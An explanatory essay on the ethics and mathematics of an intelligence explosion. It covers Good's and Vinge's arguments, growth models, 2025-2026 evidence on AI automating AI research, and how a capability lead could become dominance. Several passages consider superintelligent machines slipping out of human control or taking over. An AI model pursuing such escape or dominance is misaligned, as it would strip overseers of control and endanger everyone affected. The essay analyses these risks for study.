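# The ethics of managing rapid growth in machine intelligence

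## What rapid growth in machine intelligence means and how the debate began

Computers already outdo people at many separate tasks. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have considered that machines might come to outdo people at nearly everything, including designing better machines, and that their abilities might then grow very quickly. The ethics of managing such growth is about what people should do given that possibility, including whether anyone should build these machines at all and, if so, how soon, with what aims and on whose authority. Writers on the subject have used some of its terms in conflicting senses, so the definitions come first.

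### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community can achieve things that no single person could, but they do not qualify either because they do not function as one mind. Nobody can have a live conversation with the scientific community, for example. Under this definition, a superintelligence could run on one computer, a network, or cultured brain tissue.

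An intelligence explosion is self-reinforcing growth in machine intelligence, in which smarter machines design still smarter ones. The singularity is the supposed point at which such growth overturns human affairs. Some writers treat the two as one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, use both names for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Separating the terms is more useful because the explosion is a mechanism and the singularity is an effect it may or may not have, so a person can believe that machines will help to improve machines and still doubt that this will transform human life.

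The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast (or "hard") takeoff would last days to months, and a slow (or "soft") one would last years to decades. Usage varies here too. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom used "singularity hypothesis" for the mere possibility that the transition would take days rather than years.

Much of the early argument took place among transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, calls them a "fractious quasi-utopian movement", and they did quarrel among themselves. The extropians were a mainly libertarian group of transhumanists who gathered around the philosopher Max More in the 1990s and debated on an email list. Singularitarians think that the singularity is likely and desirable and that people should work to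 bring it about safely. Many extropians, including More, were not singularitarians.

### Good's argument and its condition

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea, which predates the term, to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Later writers most often quote a passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Irving John Good (1965).

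Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

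He made that conclusion conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected the machine to supply the method of control, so it would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to keep it that way. He does not explain in the passage where that first cooperation would come from.

Good wanted the machine built soon. His paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Gizmodo points out that accounts of his argument almost always omit this sentence. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen. His guess that the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better today, when artificial neural networks underlie the leading AI systems. He expected ultraintelligent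 machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what design principles they would use.

### Vinge's lecture of 1993

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. He spoke in March 1993 at a symposium partly sponsored by NASA, and the *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge explained in 1998 that he chose the word by analogy with general relativity and mathematics, to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. A colleague remembered the mathematician John von Neumann using the same word decades earlier, when he said that technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, considered the creation of minds greater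 than human ones essential. Without them, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

Good had written about a machine. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as such an entity.
- The link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user reasonably counts as superhumanly intelligent.
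- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

He used the term "intelligence amplification" for the third approach and for much work on networks. He suspected that it was a much easier route than AI, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He said a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test then in existence.

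Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge based his estimate on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but allowed that it could be wrong. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain's computing power by a factor of ten billion, and the singularity might never happen.

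Vinge distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. Much of the later disagreement over what to expect goes back to this distinction, because a faster mind is easier to imagine than a deeper one.

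Vinge disagreed with Good most sharply about docility. He complained that Good had described the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison shows that the less capable party does not end up in charge by default, but the argument is weaker than it sounds because people would design the first of these machines, whereas rabbits did not design humans. Bostrom made a more careful distinction in 2003. He agreed that a general superintelligence would be able to make its own plans, so that "agent" describes it better than "tool", but he saw nothing implausible in such an agent having the service of humanity as its highest goal and no wish to revolt. A machine could therefore be docile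 in Good's sense without being a tool, though it remains an open question whether anyone could build one. Vinge, who held that the singularity would come if it was possible at all, put his hope in its initiators' freedom to choose the starting conditions.

### The symposium of 1998

By the late 1990s the singularity had become a favourite topic among extropians, but the economist Robin Hanson observed in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) that thousands of conversations about it had rarely stayed on any one point long enough to test it. To focus the debate on one version of the idea, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each of them. Good was invited but did not comment. For two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join the discussion on the extropians' email list, and the web magazine *Extropy Online* published the results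 that autumn. Chislenko (1998), one of the contributors, announced the publication and passed on a description of the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview". Fifteen years later *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the discussion under a shorter list of authors (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

The thirteen were not all transhumanists. Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick were science-fiction writers. Michael Nielsen was a physicist who worked on quantum computing, and Hanson wrote as an economist. The others were Bostrom, More, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then a teenager.

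Most of them resisted some part of Vinge's picture. Hanson doubted that smarter minds would bring ever faster growth, and More predicted a "surge", a strong but continuous acceleration. Chislenko had stopped expecting a single, sudden break. Benford thought that most of humanity would not take part, while Sandberg asked whether new technology would spread fast enough to stop one group from leaving everyone else behind. Brin placed the idea in a long line of hopes for transcendence. McCluskey disliked the word "singularity" and proposed "the transcendence", and Porter wanted a grid to sort every scenario by its assumptions. Yudkowsky was almost alone in welcoming the singularity outright, because he thought greater minds would be better judges of what is good.

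The focus of the criticism surprised Vinge. He was used to audiences who doubted that a machine could ever match a human being. These critics mostly accepted that one could, but disputed his claim that nobody could know what would happen after that.

### Three claims under one word

The participants often talked past one another because, as Bostrom noted in his comment, "the singularity" could mean any of three things: extremely fast technical change, which he called verticality after the shape of the curve on a graph; the creation of superintelligence; or a point beyond which the future becomes unpredictable. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but it was unclear whether his definition included them all. If the first two came true and the third did not, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was partly mistaken about it. Bostrom thought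 the question was worth settling because it was purely verbal.

Medical research can show how rapid change, superintelligence and unpredictability can each occur without the other two. Suppose that programs good only at chemistry complete a century's worth of drug discovery in two years, and that health ministries forecast the results quite well. Change is then very fast, but it is fairly predictable and involves no superintelligence. Now suppose that a machine outthinks every scientist in every field, but each of its drugs must still go through years of trials on patients, and anyone can see which drugs are in the queue. Superintelligence then exists, but medicine advances at a familiar and foreseeable pace. Or suppose that human researchers, working at today's speed, discover a drug that slows ageing, and nobody can work out how it will affect families, pensions and politics. The future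 is then unpredictable even though there is no superintelligence and research has not sped up.

Bostrom's example was molecular manufacturing, the still hypothetical building of objects atom by atom. If it came without superintelligence, he expected very fast progress by present standards but no singularity, since designing complex machines and medical instruments would remain hard. Vinge agreed about this case, but replied more generally that verticality was a plausible side effect of superintelligence. That makes the connection between them causal and open to evidence, no longer a matter of definition.

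### Whether the future would be unknowable

Of the three claims, unpredictability matters most for ethics. Bostrom recognized that if nothing about the world after the singularity can be known, no one can tell which present actions would make it better or worse, and no one has a reason to try to improve it. He thought the claim was false. People would build or become the first superintelligence and could influence its values. Since a very powerful agent will tend to reshape the world to fit its values, anyone who knew those values would know something about the result. He conceded the lesser point that people might still be unable to imagine what living in such a world would feel like.

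Other participants reached the same conclusion with different arguments. Vinge had compared humans facing their successors to goldfish facing humans. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, while people can, and so can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. Nielsen pointed out that a prediction only has to rank some futures as more likely than others, and that the laws of physics already rule out some futures, such as those with signals that travel faster than light. The argument continued on the email list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), where Hal Finney used the insect version of the analogy to argue the opposite. Butterflies have no idea what humans are thinking, but they correctly treat a large approaching animal as a threat, which is the part of human behaviour that matters to them. People might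 likewise foresee the few things about a superintelligence that matter to their own survival.

None of this shows that the predictions would be good. Finney's butterflies owe their success to a long evolutionary history among large animals, and people have no such history with superintelligent machines. Still, the critics persuaded Vinge to defend a weaker claim. He kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable in the strong sense, but he was ready to defend only the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Hanson (1998) found little to object to in this weaker claim.

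Hanson was less satisfied with what remained. Vinge now distinguished three possibilities: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He said that if he had to bet, he would rank a very hard takeoff as the most likely. He also wrote that a soft takeoff would be far safer, that he hoped for one, and that in that case thinking ahead about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death. But he did not make speed part of the concept. Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. The complaint is fair, and it is a reason to ask which of Bostrom's three claims any argument about the singularity needs.

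If people can foresee even a little of what superintelligent machines would do, they can ask how they ought to act beforehand. This raises questions of control (what determines how the machines act), consent (who has agreed to the risk), and distribution (who gains and who loses).

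## How fast machine intelligence could grow

I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion but did not say how much better each new machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to build. These details matter because compounding growth can still be slow. A savings account that earns one percent interest a year, for example, takes about seventy years to double.

### From Good's loop to a growth rate

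Vinge argued in 1993 that minds greater than human ones would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater minds, so each step would take less time than the one before. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already given an example of this in 1985, which Ord (2026) retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose that computing speeds double every two years, and that AI systems take over the research that keeps them doubling. After the first doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total time approaches four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He takes the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then.

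The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), broke the argument into premises that a critic can deny separately. By "AI" he meant a machine at least as intelligent as a person, by "AI+" one more intelligent than any person, and by "AI++" one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

- There will be AI before long.
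- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers was cautious about timing, allowing "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also made each premise conditional on the absence of obstacles, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. He expected the biggest obstacles to involve motivation rather than ability.

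The explosion comes from the third premise, which Chalmers based on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after fifty generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never gets much above 21%. Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns of this kind could stop the process, so reasoning alone cannot settle whether his third premise is true.

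In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a system's rate of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to being improved. At first people supply most of the effort. Past a "crossover" point the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system gets smarter. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if it falls. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) gives figures for one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

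### One equation and three futures

A single equation covers most of these cases:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is growing, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent k determines how strongly the speed of improvement depends on the system's intelligence. If k is 1, doubling the intelligence doubles the speed, which produces exponential growth. If k is below 1, doubling the intelligence less than doubles the speed, and growth is slower than exponential. If k is above 1, doubling the intelligence more than doubles the speed, and I in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. The value of k depends on both design effort and recalcitrance, the two halves of Bostrom's ratio. For example, if design effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance is proportional to the square root of I, then k is 0.5.

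Suppose that I starts at 1 and that c is 1 per year.

| Time elapsed | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After three months the three futures differ by about 3%, and no existing test of machine intelligence is that precise. Telling them apart is even harder in practice than in the table, because an observer would have to estimate both c and k from the same few measurements, and a slightly higher c with a lower k can produce nearly the same early results. By the time the curves are easy to tell apart, most of the warning time has passed.

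People have made this mistake with other data. Thorstad describes a 1960 model that fitted a k > 1 curve to past world population growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026. The curve was a reasonable fit to the past because population growth had been accelerating for a long time. Growth then slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at about 11 billion people by 2100.

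Intelligence is also harder to count than people. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But the scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether progress is speeding up can therefore depend on the choice of scale. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the scale, since a quantity and its logarithm both go to infinity or neither does. What infinite growth means still depends on the quantity. If an AI system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite, the system has merely become 100% reliable at some set of tasks.

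### Whether good ideas run out

Hanson's 1998 objection was in effect an argument for a low k. Designers tend to make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort. He also argued that a one-time gain in intelligence need not raise the growth rate. In the k = 0.5 column, for example, intelligence grows at a rate of 100% a year when I is 1 but only 50% when I reaches 4, even though the system improves more each year in absolute terms.

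Thorstad, whose working paper was updated in 2025, supports the objection with evidence from other fields. Regulators in the United States approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In the most relevant case, computer chips, engineers kept doubling the number of components on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed far more people and money to keep up the pace. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. Fish would also become scarcer if a machine caught them, so he expects AI systems that do research to face the same problem.

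Believers in rapid growth can accept all of this. Their reply is that the number of researchers might grow faster than the problems get harder. Ord explains how this works using a standard model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential.

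Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The overall exponent, which plays the same role as k, is then 1 + λ − β, and it exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is explosive. With the values swapped, the exponent is 0.8 and the growth rate falls over time. Hanson and Thorstad therefore disagree with the believers largely about the sizes of λ and β. Research on drugs and crops is weak evidence about which is larger, because discoveries in those fields do not create more researchers.

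In 2025 work for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve through better algorithms, training methods and data while running on existing hardware. Progress speeds up once AI does all the research if software efficiency doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles, meaning that λ/β is above 1. In a follow-up paper the same year, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden put their central guess for this ratio a little above 1, within a range that extends well below it. They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into the same period. These are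 judgements based on limited historical data, and the central guess is too close to 1 to favour either side by much.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) express stronger concern in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the summary from GovAI, the institute where Chan works, only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI, while copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more. The researchers call their evidence preliminary but think it suggests that this growth in labour could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

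### Money, experiments and slower agents

In his contribution to the 1998 symposium, More expected a surge rather than a singularity because he doubted that a superintelligence could transform the world as fast as it could think, though he did not deny that one was possible. It would still need money for equipment, have to run experiments to find out how the world works, and depend on the cooperation of people and organizations that move at their usual pace.

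Thorstad makes a related point about bottlenecks. If an AI system makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. A better machine can exceed that limit only by shortening the remaining tenth.

Eth and Davidson's focus on software partly avoids this objection, because writing code does not require a new factory or anyone's approval. But software research requires experiments, which use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs. The rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a million AI researchers share the same computers, most of them may spend their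 time waiting. Economists have tried to measure how far extra labour can substitute for experiments, but the results are inconclusive. There is also evidence that many past improvements in algorithms worked best in very large training runs. If so, better algorithms would bring much smaller gains until someone built more computers.

Local opposition to data centres is an example of More's slower agents. In the first three months of 2026, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over three years the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion.

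*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of these advances through the economy. That spread depends on how quickly people and institutions can change their habits, rules and equipment, which has historically taken decades. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and work around them. On this view, a sudden jump in what AI can do in a laboratory need not cause a sudden change elsewhere.

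So far, surveys of business fit that expectation. Cunningham and colleagues report a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

However, slow diffusion is a better argument against a rapid transformation of society than against rapid growth in machine intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to speed up. An AI company could in principle go through several generations of systems while most hospitals and law firms were still deciding how to use the first. Diffusion also affects the loop indirectly, because customers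 and investors pay for the computers. If customers are slow to find uses for AI, the money for the next generation may run short.

Narrow improvement can also stop on its own. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some parts of the work, so progress would speed up for a while and then stall on the parts AI could not improve. If a piece of low-level software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, no amount of intelligence can more than double that efficiency.

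### How long each round takes

Ord's main contribution is to express More's intuition about delay mathematically. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in intelligence immediately helped produce the next. In reality, an AI system has to complete some work, such as designing and training a successor, before anyone benefits. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

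With k = 2, I = 1 and c = 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. Suppose instead that the system improves only once a year, each time adding the square of its current level. It reaches 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806 in the following years. This growth is extremely fast and keeps accelerating, but the level is always finite. Ord proves that making the improvements larger cannot change that. The system can reach infinity only if the time between steps shrinks toward zero quickly enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example.

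Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink that far. An AI system might take seconds to redesign the simple program that directs its work, but a better training process takes months and a new method of manufacturing chips can take decades. The fast improvements cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better, so he expects them to run out if the slow ones do not keep up. He thinks growth could plausibly start at today's human-led pace, accelerate as machines take over the research and shorten each round, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. This is close to More's surge, although growth could become far faster than anything More's critics or supporters had experienced.

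Growth could level off for many reasons. Silicon chips or neural networks may have limits well below what some other design could achieve. The available data may leave out much of what a system would need to learn, and even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to find out some things. Thorstad also relies partly on physical limits to argue that the extraordinary growth rates of the singularity hypothesis require extraordinary evidence. That standard is reasonable for the claim he is attacking, that growth will continue until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, but less reasonable for the weaker claim that AI progress might run several times faster than usual for a few years. That could happen even if k exceeded 1 only briefly or never.

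### What the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show

Several groups have tried to find out whether AI is already speeding up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues, a team of economists, made the most explicit attempt in September 2026. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs.

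Their condition has three parts. The first is the return to research, which is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. They set this return to 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how much improved algorithms raise a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The third is how much each extra point adds to research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must raise research effort about threefold, or roughly 15% per point.

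Nobody has measured that last number properly, so the economists made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model of 2026, scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. To reach it, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. An influential randomized trial from 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

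This is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, but it depends heavily on uncertain inputs. For example, the economists assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold. If that estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and the rough 9% exceeds it. But research effort has probably been growing faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they believe the true number has been rising. Two of the team had described the calibration as "very loose" in a July note published by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI capabilities, and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

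GovAI reports that, according to Anthropic, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These two findings are compatible because of bottlenecks. If 26% of a project took no time at all and the other 74% took as long as before, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed in this way, AI would have to eliminate half the work. The calculation is crude because AI also helps with the part people still lead, and some of the automated work may be extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. But it shows why the automated share can rise steeply before speed changes much. It also shows how quickly that could change, since the same calculation gives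 a tenfold gain at 90%.

Other measurements are also rising, though many of them track effort rather than results. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code may not mean more progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI presumably finds the tools useful if it spends that much on them, but the chart does not show what the spending produced.

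A more direct test compared AI systems' and human researchers' choices about what to do next in AI research. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This matters because judgement about which experiments to run is one of the human contributions most likely to become a bottleneck. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and choosing well between options is easier than coming up with them.

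At a July 2025 workshop run by CSET, a Georgetown research centre, some experts saw the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The second view has since become harder to defend as a description of the work, because AI has completed a quarter of a company's research with little supervision, which earlier software tools did not do. The evidence has not settled whether full automation would bring explosive growth.

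In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) studied that later stage. Besides the loop between AI and research, they included an economic loop in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other fields led to infinite growth within six years. Basil Halperin worked on both this paper and the September calibration, and the results do not conflict, because the calibration concerns today's partial automation and the simulation begins after the hardest part of automation is done. In the simulation, bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but More and Thorstad doubt that it will. If Ord is right about generation times, growth becomes infinite only because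 the equations are continuous, although it could still be very fast.

Forecasters disagree about how soon any of this might happen. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the rate of growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two questions are different, because a system might build its successor without tripling the rate of growth.

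Better measurements would narrow the disagreement, but Ord argues they cannot end it. Whether growth would reach infinity depends on the whole future relationship between intelligence and improvement, and slow growth can come before or after fast growth. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be accelerating, but this would not show it was heading for infinity. He suggests that regulators ask AI companies to report their generation times as well as their systems' capabilities.

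He also warns against worrying only about an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and then never accelerated it again, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did at the human pace.

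## Why the speed of growth would matter ethically

If AI made research ten times faster, as in Ord's example, both the benefits and the dangers would arrive sooner. Speed has no moral value of its own, but it could change what people ought to do, because a group with a small lead could become far more powerful than its rivals, and events could happen faster than people can deliberate about them.

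### How a lead in time becomes a lead in power

Suppose that two groups build AI systems that improve along the same curve. Capability doubles every d months, and one group is L months ahead. The leader's system is then more capable than its rival's by a factor of

2^(L/d)

What matters is how long the lead is compared with the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead needed to be ten times ahead |
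|---|---|---|
| 15 years | about 1% | 50 years |
| 1 year | 19% | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 8-fold | 3.3 months |
| 1 week | about 8,000-fold | 23 days |

The world economy takes very roughly 15 years to double, and at that pace hardly anyone would notice if one group had a three-month lead over another. If capability doubled every week, the same lead would put the first group thirteen doublings ahead, even though both groups were improving at the same rate.

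Having eight times the capability does not give a group eight times the power; a group with eight times as many AI researchers is not eight times as likely to win a war, for example. The formula also assumes steady exponential growth, which keeps the ratio between the two groups constant. If growth accelerates, the ratio rises. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of two economies that follow the curve e^(t²), with one economy one unit of time ahead of the other. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large when the follower is at t = 1 and about 150 times as large when the follower is at t = 2.

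If growth levels off instead, the follower reaches the same level three months later and the advantage disappears. A temporary leader therefore gains lasting power only if it uses its advantage before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to Russia, which increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology. That advantage was temporary, but Russia still has much of the land.

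### Growth against diffusion

The formula takes the lead as given, but in his contribution to the 1998 symposium, Anders Sandberg asked what determines it. He argued that differences between groups grow if technological change builds on itself and runs faster than knowledge spreads. Rich countries can pay for the scientists and engineers who produce the next round of growth, while researchers in poor countries often cannot afford the journals in their own fields. But technology also spreads through trade, publication and imitation. Swedes in the 1980s called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because almost only rich people had one, but by 1998 so many people did that it was no longer a sign of wealth.

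Sandberg's argument implies a limit on L, because a lead cannot last much longer than rivals need to copy the leader. If copying takes six months and capability doubles every 15 years, the leader is never more than about 2% ahead. If capability doubles every month and copying still takes six months, the leader can be 64 times as capable as its rivals. If AI also cuts the copying time to two weeks, that ratio falls to about 1.4. Sandberg expected greater intelligence to speed up both growth and diffusion, and he did not think it was obvious which would speed up more.

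He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field at once. As knowledge grows, each project needs more kinds of specialist, so the smallest group that could keep developing technology indefinitely is probably between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. This argument would be weaker if AI systems could replace the specialists.

Some of the extropians imagined "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Sandberg thought that a technology would have to meet demanding conditions to have this effect:

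- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple measures such as hiding or infiltration.
- Its owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing something similar.
- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it to dominate, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Sandberg's counterexample was nuclear weapons. The United States had them first but could not control their development worldwide, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. He expected superintelligence to be similar, with plenty of earlier research, competing groups and prototypes. The comparison is a good reminder that a group seeking dominance has to do much more than invent something. It is less useful for predicting how long a lead in AI would last, because owning a bomb did not help the Americans design the next one much faster,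 whereas an AI system might help design its successor.

Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 contributors, doubted that superior intelligence implies dominance, and pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Very intelligent machines might have neither the inclination nor the ability to control everything people care about. They might instead occupy a niche that humans do not use, much as humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition. In that case, large parts of human life would go on as before.

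Nielsen was right that intelligence and power are different, but his examples are only partly reassuring. Humans have driven many species to extinction without wanting to dominate them, by using the same land. Whether a machine would compete with people for resources depends on its aims, and a machine with no ambitions of its own could still work for ambitious people.

### Whether growth would stay in one place

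In late 2008 two other contributors to the symposium, Hanson and Yudkowsky, debated the question at much greater length in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints those posts, which argue about "foom", Yudkowsky's word for an AI's very rapid improvement of itself. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously, but disagreed about whether one project could take off alone. According to the writer Kaj Sotala's summary in the same book, Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%.

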